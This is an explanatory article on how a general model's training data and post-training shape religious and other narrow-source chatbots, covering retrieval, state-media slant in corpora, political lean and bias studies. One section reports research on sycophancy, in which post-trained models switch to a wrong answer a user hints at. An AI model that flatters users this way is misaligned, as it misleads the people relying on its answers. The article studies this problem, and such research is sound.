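# How a general model's training data affects products that claim a narrow source

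## How a product with a narrow source is built on a general model

A narrow-source product is an AI product whose maker presents it as answering only from a stated, limited set of texts. That set, the named source, may be a scripture, a body of case law, a user's own files or, as with the Catholic service Magisterium AI, the documents of a church. Most makers build these products on a general model, which is a language model trained on broad text and used in many different products, instead of training their own. The answers therefore depend on both the named source, which may fit in one small book, and the text from which the general model first learned to produce language, which runs to billions of words or more. Makers and journalists often describe the product as if it drew only on the named source.

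### From corpus to answer

A general model first learns to predict words by training on a very large body of text, called the pretraining corpus. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) report in *BERT* that they trained Google's language model of that name on a collection of books with 800 million words and the English Wikipedia, with 2.5 billion. Their software selected 15% of the words and word fragments, hid most of those, and trained the model to predict the originals from the text on both sides. Chat models such as those behind ChatGPT instead learn to predict the next word from the words before it.

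Pretraining produces a model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model answers. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million weights and the larger has 340 million.

A pretrained model continues text but has not yet been trained to answer questions. In post-training, the developer trains it further to be an assistant with a particular manner and rules, such as refusing to explain how to make a petrol bomb. Fine-tuning is the broader term for training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts or examples, and a product's maker can sometimes do it too. Fine-tuning takes little computing because it starts from the pretrained weights and adjusts them. Given the pretrained model, Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any of their fine-tuned results in an hour or less on one of Google's specialised processors.

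A product's maker usually starts with a model that its developer has already pretrained and post-trained. Most often, the maker pays for access to the model on the developer's servers and has no say over the training corpus. A maker who downloads a model and fine-tunes it changes the weights, but the model was still pretrained on the developer's corpus.

The maker does control the standing instructions, a text that the product sends to the model with every question and that users normally do not see. The maker can use them to set a tone of voice, tell the model to keep to certain passages, or ask for abstention, which means declining to answer when the named source does not settle the question. Many makers add retrieval, in which software searches the named source for passages that fit the question and gives them to the model, though it can fetch the wrong ones. The instructions, question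 and passages together form the context, which is everything the model reads when it answers. A very simple product may have no retrieval, only an instruction and a connection to someone else's model.

The model then writes the answer piece by piece from both the context and the weights. No setting removes the weights from this step, because the model could not form a sentence without them. An answer is faithful if the supplied passages support every claim in it, whether or not the passages are true. Outside knowledge is content in an answer that comes from the weights and not from the named source or the question. A knowledge conflict arises when the context supports one answer and the weights make a different one more likely. For example, Martin Luther's catechism counts the ban on killing as the fifth commandment, while most English-speaking Protestants count it as the sixth. A model trained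 on a great deal of English Protestant writing could give either number when Luther's text is in its context.

Outside knowledge is easiest to spot when the named source is old and the question is about something recent. In *When Bhagavad Gita Goes GPT, What Happens to Priests?* (2023), Ali reported on at least five Indian chatbots that offered guidance from the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture of 700 verses. The Indian news site The Quint put more than 120 prompts to them, and most gave favourable opinions of the prime minister, Narendra Modi, and the Hindu nationalist organisation RSS, although the poem predates both. Nirant Kasliwal, a machine-learning consultant, told Ali that the underlying model's flaws and strengths "seep or leak into your final output" unless the developer works hard at guardrails, meaning rules that keep a chatbot on its subject. He also put the cost of building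 such a chatbot at under $10, since the holy book is free. A cost that low suggests that the maker has to build little of the system.

### Two designs from Kyoto

A research group at Kyoto University has built chatbots that find text and chatbots that write it, which makes its work a useful comparison. Seiji Kumagai, a scholar of Buddhism, leads the group with the programmer Toshikazu Furuya, whose company Teraverse now develops the software.

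Their first product, BuddhaBot, dates from March 2021. According to the launch announcement, Kyoto University's *ブッダで悩みを解決、仏教対話 AI「ブッダボット」の開発* (2021), the group drew up a list of questions and answers from the Suttanipāta, which it describes as the oldest Buddhist scripture. The group kept only teachings that a modern reader could understand, because much in a text 2,500 years old no longer fits modern life. Kumagai wrote in Kyoto University's *Development of Buddhist AI, AR, and VR* (2022) that the list began with about 200 items and had passed 1,000 by October 2022. When a user types a question, the program finds the stored item that fits it best and returns the stored sentence in the scripture's wording. The university calls the program "non-generative" because it doesn't compose any text.

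The finding is the work of Sentence-BERT, a method that the university's documents credit to Google. In fact it comes from the Technical University of Darmstadt, where Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, adapted Google's BERT. Their program converts each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that sentences of similar meaning get similar lists. It can then score any two sentences u and v by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

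cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A score near 1 means the vectors point almost the same way. The new method found the closest pair among 10,000 sentences in about five seconds, compared with about 65 hours for plain BERT.

So even BuddhaBot, which never writes a word, depends on a pretrained model to choose the verse. Reimers and Gurevych started from BERT's weights and fine-tuned them for less than 20 minutes on pairs of sentences that people had labelled as contradicting, implying or having no bearing on each other. The resulting measure of likeness owes a good deal to encyclopedia articles and nothing in particular to Buddhist thought. (BuddhaBot worked in Japanese and so presumably used a Japanese or multilingual relative of the original model. The launch announcement says only "BERT".)

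Two results in *Sentence-BERT* suggest that the training text matters for this kind of matching. On one standard test of sentence similarity, the method scored 73 or 74 out of 100 for agreement with human ratings, while a rival trained on news, question-and-answer pages and discussion forums scored 77. Reimers and Gurevych thought the rival's training data suited that test better. On another test, which used arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, the smaller model scored 74 when its training had covered all three topics and 51 when it was tested on a topic left out of its training. Neither test involved scripture, so the results don't provide a figure for BuddhaBot. The harm from a poor match there is limited, because although the user may get an unhelpful verse, it will be one that the scholars put on the list.

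The design that made BuddhaBot safe also kept it from explaining its verses or fitting them to the question. In July 2023 the group announced BuddhaBot-Plus, which could do both. According to Kyoto University's *仏教対話AI の進化* (2023), the new program still shows a line of scripture first. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, adds an interpretation in round brackets. Arab News printed an example in which a user wanted to start using social media. The program returned the line "people who stick to nothing and have nothing extra are wonderful". ChatGPT explained that each person is free to decide about joining, though it is important to keep only necessary things and not cling to useless ones.

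The second half of that explanation is a fair paraphrase of the verse, but the freedom to decide is not in the verse, and a stricter reader could take it as advice to stay away. The permissiveness may come from pretraining, from the obliging manner ChatGPT gets from post-training, or from an instruction the makers wrote. We can't tell which from the answer alone.

The Protestant Catechism-Bot uses the same design as BuddhaBot-Plus, but with Christian texts. Kyoto University's *Development of Christian AI*, published in English in March 2026, describes the steps. The program selects the passage it rates most relevant from the New Testament, Luther's Small Catechism of 1529 or the Westminster Shorter Catechism of 1648, a summary of Reformed church doctrine. It then generates an explanation "based on OpenAI's large-scale language database". ChatGPT generates this explanation from its weights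 and the text in its context, so the word "database" is misleading if it suggests a store of documents that the program searches.

The same document warns that "supplementary explanations by ChatGPT may involve hallucinations", meaning fluent statements with no basis in fact or in the text supplied. The university applies this warning to the part that ChatGPT writes and treats the quoted catechism as safe. This distinction is roughly right, but human editors had already changed the named source before any model used it. The team edited its list of questions and answers into simple Japanese for readers with no knowledge of Christianity, keeping the grammar and meaning of the originals as far as it could.

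### Four claims that sound alike

Raihan Khan, a student in Kolkata, launched QuranGPT in March 2023, and by his account it handled more than 60,000 searches in its first 36 hours. Khan told The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, that the chatbot is trained on the Quran and uses GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general model from OpenAI. If "trained on" has its technical sense, this description leaves out nearly all of the training, which OpenAI had done on other text before Khan began. The article does not specify whether Khan fine-tuned the model on the Quran, built a program that retrieves verses and puts them in the context, or instructed the model to answer from the Quran. Only fine-tuning would have involved training the model on the Quran.

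"Trained on" is often used loosely. Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand. What Could Go Wrong?* lists QuranGPT and Buddhabot among chatbots "trained on religious texts". A Kyodo report from February 2026, published by Associated Press of Pakistan as *Kyoto University develops AI monk robot equipped with Buddhist scriptures*, describes a robot monk both as trained on Buddhist scriptures and as running a chatbot derived from ChatGPT. Kyoto University's glossaries use "trained on" and "learn" both for BuddhaBot's list of stored answers and for the unspecified method the group used to get ChatGPT to draw on a text.

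At least four different claims can hide behind such wording:

- Trained only on the source: no other text shaped the weights.
- Reads only the source: apart from the instructions and the question, the context holds nothing but passages from the named source.
- Cites only the source: every quotation or reference in the answer points to the named source.
- Agrees with the source: what the answer says is what the named source teaches.

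None of the last three guarantees the others. A general model with no documents in its context may still give an explanation of the Lord's Prayer that agrees with Luther's, because his catechism is all over the internet. An answer can also cite a real verse and misrepresent it. Aaryaa Joshi, a researcher on Hinduism whom Ali interviewed, objected that a verse of the Gita has four parts and that nobody can take one part and conclude that Hinduism permits killing. And a product can retrieve a passage from the right book and still add outside knowledge to it, as with the verse about having nothing extra.

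Advertising tends to move from claiming that a product uses a source to claiming that its answers agree with that source. Japan Today's *Need spiritual guidance?*, an Associated Press report of August 2026, describes an app from the Indian guru Sadhguru that answers questions using a database of his teachings. Taken literally, that is a claim about what the model reads. In the same report, Vikas Sahu, who founded one of several chatbots called GitaGPT, says he trusts the product because it rests on the word of God: "How could Krishna steer anyone wrong?" Sahu is claiming that the chatbot's answers agree with the book, and the only evidence offered is the choice of book.

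### Who could check

The question for any narrow-source product built on a general model is which of the four claims can be true and who can find out.

If a maker names a general model as the basis of its product, the product was not "trained only on the source", because the general model also learned from other text. Some makers acknowledge this. Fardeem Munir, who founded HadithGPT, a chatbot for the sayings of the Prophet Muhammad, told The National that the underlying models learned from an internet where Islamophobia is a serious problem. How much of that prejudice reaches the chatbot's answers has to be measured separately.

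The claim that a product "reads only the source" can be true, and the maker can confirm it from the product's records of what went into the context. A user sees only the answer. Outsiders can most easily test the claim that the product "cites only the source", by comparing the answer with the source.

Checking whether an answer agrees with the source takes a reader who knows the text well, and sometimes parts of the text contradict each other. Luther's catechism teaches that Christ's body and blood are truly present in the bread and wine of communion. The Westminster catechism says that believers receive them by faith and not in a bodily way. The Catechism-Bot's source contains both catechisms, so no single answer about communion can agree with all of it. The university is setting up a system for several Christian scholars to cross-check the list of questions and answers, but that list does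 not include ChatGPT's explanations.

An observer also can't easily trace a good answer to its cause. During a software update, Khan saw that one user had asked QuranGPT, "Can I beat my wife?" The reply urged discussion and nonviolence, according to Scientific American. That reply may reflect the verses in the context, Khan's instructions or OpenAI's post-training. To separate their effects, someone would have to change one while keeping the others the same.

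The parts also change without notice to the user. BuddhaBot-Plus kept its name but ran on GPT-4 at its launch and on o1-mini, a different OpenAI model, by February 2025, according to Kyoto University's *Launch of BuddhaBot (Buddhist Dialogue AI) for Buddhist Communities Overseas Use* (2025). The announcement also said that BuddhaBot-Plus had solved "the issue of information sources" by learning the original texts, which is a stronger claim than the warning about hallucinations a year later would support. Outsiders could not test this claim because the group had not released the program to the public and planned to begin with 100 to 200 monks in Bhutan.

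## What pretraining leaves in the model

Anyone who builds a product on another developer's general model inherits whatever that developer's training put into the weights. Most of that training consists of predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then adjusts the weights to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. A recent model goes through this process trillions of times.

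### How frequency becomes probability

The penalty for each guess is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually followed. A probability near 1 costs almost nothing, and a probability near 0 costs a great deal. Suppose that the same stretch of text occurs N times in the corpus and that a word w follows it n(w) times. The average penalty over those N cases is

L = −Σ (n(w) / N) · log p(w)

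and it is smallest when p(w) = n(w) / N for every word. The model does best, in other words, by matching the frequencies in its corpus.

Luther counted the ban on killing as the fifth commandment. If it appears as the sixth in 90 out of 100 training passages and as the fifth in the other 10, training pushes the model towards a 90% probability for "sixth". When Luther's name comes earlier in the passage, the frequencies after it are different, and a well-trained model can still answer "fifth". The language of a question can shift the probabilities in the same way, because the content of texts differs between languages.

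Real corpora rarely repeat a long passage exactly, and a model has too few weights to store its whole corpus word for word, so it uses the same weights for many similar passages. Training therefore repeatedly reinforces a claim that thousands of pages make in different words, while a claim on three pages may leave no usable trace. If many pages make a claim in the same words, the model may memorise the phrase and reproduce it exactly.

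A model learns associations and framings during pretraining in the same way it learns facts. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, cite a 2021 test of GPT-3, which had then been pretrained but not post-trained. When a prompt mentioned Muslims, 66% of its continuations referred to violence, compared with 5% to 15% for other religious groups. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found a difference in framing between a Russian state outlet, which wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", and a Ukrainian one, which wrote that Russia "annexed" it. A model that has seen one of these verbs far more often than the other will tend to use it, and each verb implies a political position.

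The formula used in pretraining doesn't measure whether a text is true or who wrote it. If a thousand websites carry the same press release, it counts a thousand times, unless the developer removes the copies before training.

A slant is a consistent lean in what a model asserts, recommends or leaves out. It can come from next-word training on the corpus or from post-training, when the developer applies further examples and rules. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example instructions and answers. Preference training follows, and makes the model more likely to give answers that people or other models preferred. The maker of a narrow-source product usually cannot see the corpus or the post-training data.

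### State media in the corpus

State-controlled media offer a good test of how pretraining data affects a model, because they produce a great deal of text with the same lean and often the same wording. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) traces such text from web pages to chatbot answers in six studies.

A comparison based on shared five-word sequences matched about 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open pretraining corpus, to news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. These documents made up 1.64% of the corpus's Chinese documents and were about 41 times as common in it as Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the match rate was as high as 24%. This higher rate matters more for questions about Chinese politics, because the model draws mainly on text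 about that subject to answer them.

Li and colleagues counted by publisher instead. They extracted 118 million state media articles, from 136 countries and in 114 languages, from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections of web pages for pretraining. By their count, state outlets supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages. The two studies used different corpora, which may explain part of the gap, but a count by web address also misses official wording on other sites. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of Waight's co-authors, described how the same phrasing passes through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until it looks like general information.

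State media's share of pages is much larger in some languages with few web pages, including Uyghur (17.8%), Turkmen (8.3%) and Belarusian (7.8%). A high share doesn't always mean propaganda, because "state media" in this dataset includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. In Norwegian Nynorsk, independent outlets produced all of the 7.7% that came from state media. In Uyghur, outlets under state control produced 58.5% of the state media pages, or roughly a tenth of all Uyghur pages. That figure doesn't identify the government responsible, since the database behind the labels moved the US agency that runs Radio Free Asia into the controlled category in 2025.

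In English, state media made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of each crawl (a round of collecting web pages). Within that share, the part from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. These figures apply the 2025 outlet labels to every year. With the 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%. Li and colleagues attribute the last sharp rise, from late 2024, to publishers blocking web crawlers. The number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed much less.

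Finding a text in an open corpus doesn't prove that a commercial model learned from it, because the developer may have filtered it out. Waight and colleagues therefore gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from Chinese state media. The models supplied the expected second half 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they did for phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. Solomon Messing, another co-author, repeated the test on 2026 models with 2,000 phrases, half of them from state media, and found much higher completion rates. Both tests show that developers have not filtered this material out.

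The best evidence of cause comes from an experiment on Llama-2-13b, a Meta model that anyone can download. Waight and colleagues continued its next-word training on state-coordinated news and compared its answers with the original model's. After as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer to questions in Chinese nearly 80% of the time. For example, the original answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, while the retrained model answered no and called China's socialist system a form of democracy. Training on other Chinese text produced a smaller shift, according to Princeton SPIA, so additional Chinese text alone doesn't explain the whole effect. Answers in other languages also shifted, most of all in those with a script similar to Chinese.

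The experiment changed only the text, so it shows that state media in a corpus can slant a model, but not how large the effect is in a commercial model. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' article in Good Authority, warns that recently added documents influence a model more. Llama 2 was trained on the state news last and in concentrated form, whereas a commercial model is trained on it scattered among trillions of other words and then goes through post-training.

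For commercial models, Waight and colleagues had to rely on comparing answers across languages. Nine annotators, who did not know which answer came from which language, compared answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions. They rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 75.3% of the comparisons. The team then extended the method to 37 countries that each have their own dominant language. Where the press was less free, answers in the country's language favoured the government more than answers in English did. Messing's newer version, with 38 countries, found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this pro-government lean.

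Comparing one model's answers in different languages rules out some explanations, such as a developer's general policy of being polite about governments. But developers may also post-train a model on different examples in each language. The English answers aren't a neutral baseline either, since the same gap would appear if they were unusually harsh. Messing found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was strongly favourable to China in both languages, so the gap between its Chinese and English answers is a poor measure of how far it leans.

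The language result suggests that two people who ask a narrow-source product the same question about the same documents could get different outside knowledge because one asks in Turkish and the other in English.

State media can also affect an answer through retrieval, without any change to the weights. Li and colleagues asked four models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories and gave them state media articles. The articles lowered the models' agreement with Wikipedia about who holds a territory in 8 of 16 set-ups and raised it in 2. Answers diverged most between languages when the software retrieved only English-language articles from the country whose language the question was in. A slanted answer about Crimea could therefore come from the training data or the retrieved passages, and a reader couldn't tell which from the answer alone.

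### Political text at both stages

Waight and colleagues added text to a model whose original corpus Meta had not published. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, worked with OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose corpora are open. They chose these three models because their training texts don't overlap. They also had the post-training data for OLMo 3.

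Two other language models, with one as tie-breaker, sorted about 1.4 million sampled English documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. In the pretraining corpora, an average of 5.4% of documents leaned left or right, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1. OLMo 3's post-training data had less political text, 2.46% on average, but the ratio was more lopsided, at 6.28 to 1 in the supervised fine-tuning examples and 4.46 to 1 in the preference training data. These ratios may be too low, because in a check against news articles that people had labelled, the sorting caught 75% of the right-leaning pieces but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

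Ceron and colleagues then scored each dataset on eight policy issues, such as stricter migration rules or a larger welfare state. With S documents in support and O opposed, the score is

(S − O) / (S + O)

which runs from −1 to 1. They scored the models with 239 statements from voting guides in seven European countries. Each statement went to a model in 72 versions, 30 times each, to average out the effects of wording and chance. Across the eight issues, the scores of models and datasets had an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3, the figure was already 0.92 between the pretrained model and its main corpus, and it reached 0.96 between the model after supervised fine-tuning and the data for that stage.

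Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between data and answers is already in place after pretraining, but they acknowledge that the correlation doesn't establish that changing the data would change the model. Each correlation rests on only eight points. The pretraining corpora are also so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model would probably match a corpus it had never seen almost as well as its own. And because OLMo 3's pretraining and post-training data lean the same way on all eight issues, a lean in the finished model could come from either.

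### Swapping the tuning data

Separating the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning requires changing one stage and keeping the other the same. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this for cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement that psychologists first described in people. Pretraining several models from scratch would have cost too much, so they kept the pretrained models and swapped the instruction data, the example instructions and answers used in supervised fine-tuning. They call this method cross-tuning.

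1. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, along with the instruction data that each model's tuned version had originally learned from. OLMo's set, Tulu-2, consists of conversations. T5's set, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format.
2. They fine-tuned each model on its own set three times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines such things as the order of the examples. This measured how much the biases vary by chance.
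3. They fine-tuned OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again three times each.
4. They tested all the models for 32 biases and recorded each model's results as a list of 32 scores.
5. They grouped the lists by pretrained model and then by instruction data, and measured which grouping put similar lists together.

Each bias score comes from a pair of prompts. To test for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, one prompt asks what percentage to allocate to some purpose. The other asks the same question after asking whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. The score is the difference between the answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model shows the same bias people typically do.

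If instruction data caused the biases, the two models tuned on Flan should have similar lists, whatever their pretraining. In fact the lists mostly followed the pretrained model. One measure of grouping, the silhouette score, compares a model's average distance from its own group (a) with its average distance from the other group (b):

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average was 0.104 for groups based on pretraining, 0.028 for groups based on instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. The result held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned on two instruction datasets.

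A perfect silhouette score is 1, so even the better grouping was loose. When Itzhak and colleagues used the scores for individual test scenarios instead of one average per bias, grouping by instruction data also beat chance, with a silhouette score of 0.034 compared with 0.066 for pretraining, so tuning left a trace too, though a smaller one. The design also favors pretraining, because the team used a form of fine-tuning that adjusts the model only through a small set of added weights. The Llama 2 and Mistral versions had full fine-tuning, which partly addresses that objection. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and internal design as well as in corpus, and the swap can't separate those differences from the effect of the text.

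### Biases that appear after tuning

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They studied cue-induced biases, in which an irrelevant hint in the prompt changes a model's answer, using seven kinds of cue. In the simplest, the user remarks that the answer is probably C. Others include an irrelevant argument or fact that points to a wrong answer, worked examples with wrong answers, and a made-up earlier reply presented as the model's own.

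The team asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without the cue. They counted a flip when the model chose the right answer without the cue and the answer that the cue suggested with it. They then ran the same prompts on the pretrained version of each model and on the version after post-training:

| Model | Flips, pretrained version | Flips, post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
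| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Raw counts can mislead, because a model that gets fewer questions right without the cue has fewer chances to flip. For OLMo 2, Gupta and colleagues also report the flip rate among questions the model could answer without the cue. That rate was 5.3% for the pretrained version and 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training.

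Gupta and colleagues also compared each model's internal activations, the values it computes while processing a prompt, on questions where it flipped and questions where it didn't. In the post-trained models, the activations differed in a clear pattern. Subtracting that pattern during processing restored the right answer in 7% to 20% of the flipped cases, compared with under 5% for a random pattern of the same strength. The pretrained models, except Qwen, had only a weak version of the pattern.

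Qwen 2.5 is the exception, since its pretrained version flipped more often than the tuned one. Its developers had used earlier tuned models to filter the pretraining corpus and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation, but their comparison can't test it. If it is right, a tuned assistant's habits can pass into the next model's corpus, which makes it harder to tell whether a slant came from the corpus or from post-training.

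The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Itzhak and colleagues compared tuned models with one another to find what made their biases differ. Gupta and colleagues compared tuned models with their own pretrained versions to see whether the bias was there before tuning. Results from a belief bias test in the cross-tuning paper show how both can be right. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than by its logic. On valid arguments, pretrained OLMo scored 0.04 and pretrained T5 scored −0.03, neither clearly different from zero. After their original fine-tuning, the scores were −0.32 and 0.50. Tuning brought out a bias in both models, but in opposite directions. After the swap, most of the models built on OLMo still scored negative and most of those built on T5 still scored positive.

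The two studies also cover different biases. The 32 in the cross-tuning study include framing, loss aversion and stereotyping, while Gupta and colleagues tested only hints in multiple-choice questions that the models had to answer with a single letter. Anchoring resembles both groups, since a stray number in a question works much like a suggested answer. Neither team ran a direct test, which would be to swap the instruction data between two of Gupta's pretrained models and check whether their responses to the seven cues followed the data.

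Both kinds of bias could affect a narrow-source product. A user who asks a scripture chatbot, "Surely this verse forbids it?" gives the kind of cue that Gupta and colleagues tested, and the model's tendency to agree may come more from post-training than from pretraining text about the verse. But neither study measured which government, party or religion a model favours. The Llama 2 experiment shows that the corpus can cause that kind of slant, and OLMo 3's lopsided tuning data make post-training a plausible cause too. None of these results quantifies either stage's contribution in a commercial model.

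### What the AllFaith tests measured

In May 2026, a consortium of religiously affiliated universities (Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva) published a set of tests called AllFaith. Jenkins (2026) reported that the researchers had studied 14 AI models, but 14 is the number of religious groups in the test about religious conversion. The papers describe 20 models in that test and 27 in a test of whether models mention religion at all.

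In that test, by Israelsen and colleagues, a simulated user says they have belonged to one religion all their life but feel drawn to another, and asks for the model's thoughts. The 14 groups, which include atheists and agnostics, make 182 ordered pairs, so the 20 models produced 3,640 answers. GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strong discouragement) to 7 (strong encouragement). As a check, six people rated 28 of the answers, and GPT-5.4's rating was within one point of their consensus in 88% of cases.

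For each religion, the researchers took the average rating when the user wanted to join it (J) and subtracted the average rating when the user wanted to leave it (L). A model that encouraged or discouraged every change equally would have a J − L score of 0 for every religion. Averaged over the models, Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism scored highest, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism scored lowest. Individual models differed considerably. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and two Chinese models strongly disfavoured it.

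Israelsen and colleagues also divided the variation in the ratings by source. The religions in the question accounted for 30.2% of it, whichever model answered. Another 14.8% came from some models being more encouraging than others overall, and 21.1% from particular models treating particular religions differently. None of these factors explained the remaining 34.0%. The researchers thought the two model-related parts, 35.9% together, were too large to come from pretraining alone, and supposed that post-training plays a crucial role.

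That is a reasonable guess, but the division can't confirm it. The companies behind these models use different corpora and different post-training methods, so a difference between two models may come from either stage. Agreement between models is no easier to interpret, because their corpora draw on much of the same web and their developers also train them towards similar manners, such as caution about drastic decisions. Some religions don't accept converts, as the paper points out, so a discouraging answer about joining one may be accurate. For this reason the researchers don't call every asymmetry a bias.

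One answer from the test shows how pretraining and post-training can both shape a response. When a Jewish user felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned of failed prophecies and of the psychological harm that former members report. GPT-5.4 gave this answer the lowest rating. The content presumably comes from the pretraining corpus, since journalists and former members have written about the group at length. Claude may have led with a warning because post-training rewarded protecting users from harm, or because most web pages in the corpus that discuss joining the group are warnings.

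Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, measured how often models leave religion out of their answers. They asked 27 models 150 questions about subjects such as forgiveness, addiction and honesty, without mentioning religion or putting any instructions in the context. Any reference to a religion, religious practice or religious leader counted as a mention, and on average 8.4% of the models' answers had one. In a separate survey, 1,125 US adults said whether they would expect religion in an answer. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), people rated religion as relevant to grief and loss 59% of the time, while the models mentioned it 16% of the time. For ethical questions, such as whether one may lie to friends, the figures were 45% and 5%.

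These gaps are larger than they would be for ordinary questions, because Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which people's expectations and models' answers differed most. The survey also asked about a conversation between two ordinary people, and someone may expect a friend to mention prayer without wanting it from a chatbot. The scoring may also have missed some mentions. For example, a GPT-5.4 answer printed in the paper received a zero even though it recommends talking to a "spiritual advisor", among others. Still, an average of 8.4% is low under such generous rules, and it is hard to explain by scoring errors alone.

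The low figure could come from either pretraining or post-training. Web corpora contain plenty of religious writing, but they also contain a great many secular advice columns, and a model may draw on those first when a question doesn't mention religion. Wingate and colleagues suggest that alignment incentives and safety policies may favour secular or therapeutic advice. However, they found almost no mention of religion in the documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic set out how their models should behave, so the omission doesn't appear to be a written policy. The paper lists training data, alignment, prompts and the evaluation itself as possible reasons why some models mention religion more than others.

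Different training histories can produce the same slant, so measuring a slant doesn't show what caused it. Finding the cause would take experiments like those on state media and cognitive biases. Researchers could ask a model the conversion questions before and after post-training, add religious text to its training corpus, or swap its instruction data. For the leading commercial models, only the developers can run these experiments, because they don't release the pretrained versions or the data. Others can run them on open models, although Ceron and colleagues found that pretrained versions often answer direct questions inconsistently.

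Both AllFaith papers tested general models without documents or standing instructions. A chatbot such as QuranGPT or the Catechism-Bot adds its maker's instructions, passages of scripture or both. These additions may weaken the underlying model's slant, hide it or add another.

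## Limiting what the model reads

A model's weights shape every answer, even when the product retrieves passages from its source. Makers of narrow-source products often cite retrieval as the reason their answers come from the source, but that depends on how often the passages override what the model learned in training. Researchers have been measuring this since at least 2021, mostly on small models that anyone can download.

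### How retrieval works

The maker's software carries out the first two steps below once, before anyone asks a question, and the other three for every question.

1. It splits the named source into passages, or chunks. Oestreich, Bley and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge and Retrieval Behavior in RAG Fine-Tuning for Electronic Design Automation*, used chunks of 128 tokens, or about 100 English words.
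2. It builds an index. A small pretrained model, often a relative of Sentence-BERT, converts each passage into a vector.
3. It searches. The same small model converts the question into a vector, and the software picks the few passages whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it. Some systems instead compare the words that question and passage share, and give rare words more weight.
4. It inserts the chosen passages into the context.
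5. The general model generates an answer from the whole context.

Splitting can separate a rule from its exception. The search finds passages that resemble the question, and these may not answer it.

In the last step, the model assigns a probability to every possible answer:

p(answer | question, passages; weights)

It writes one token at a time, so this probability is a product. With a for the answer, q for the question, c for the passages and θ for the weights,

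p(a | q, c; θ) = ∏ p(aₜ | a₁ … aₜ₋₁, q, c; θ)

Retrieval changes the passages the model reads, c, but not its weights, θ. If c is empty, the model still gives an answer, which researchers call the closed-book answer. Retrieval succeeds when adding c shifts most of the probability to the answer in the passages.

Outside knowledge can enter the answer in four situations. The passages may contradict what the model learned in training. The named source may not address the question, so the model fills the gap. The search may return irrelevant passages. Or a relevant passage may need interpreting, like the verse about having nothing extra that BuddhaBot-Plus explained.

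### When a passage contradicts the weights

When an answer matches both the passage and the training data, it could have come from either, so researchers alter the passage to see which one the model used. For example, the US Constitution sets a minimum age of 35 for the president. To test a chatbot meant to answer from the Constitution's text, a tester can change the 35 to 40 in the passage and ask about the age limit. If the chatbot answers 40, it followed the passage, and if it answers 35, the number almost certainly came from its training data.

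Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, developed a measure for such tests. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly with the original passage, then replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name, date or number. If p_o is the share of replies that give the original answer and p_s the share that give the substitute, the memorisation ratio is

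M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

The ratio leaves out every reply that matches neither the original nor the altered answer, including refusals and invented answers. Suppose the tester alters 100 passages of the Constitution. One chatbot gives the original answer 18 times, the altered answer 54 times and something else 28 times, so its ratio is 18 / (18 + 54), or 25%. A second chatbot gives the original answer 10 times, the altered answer 30 times and something else 60 times. Its ratio is also 25%, though it followed the passage only 30 times, compared with 54 for the first.

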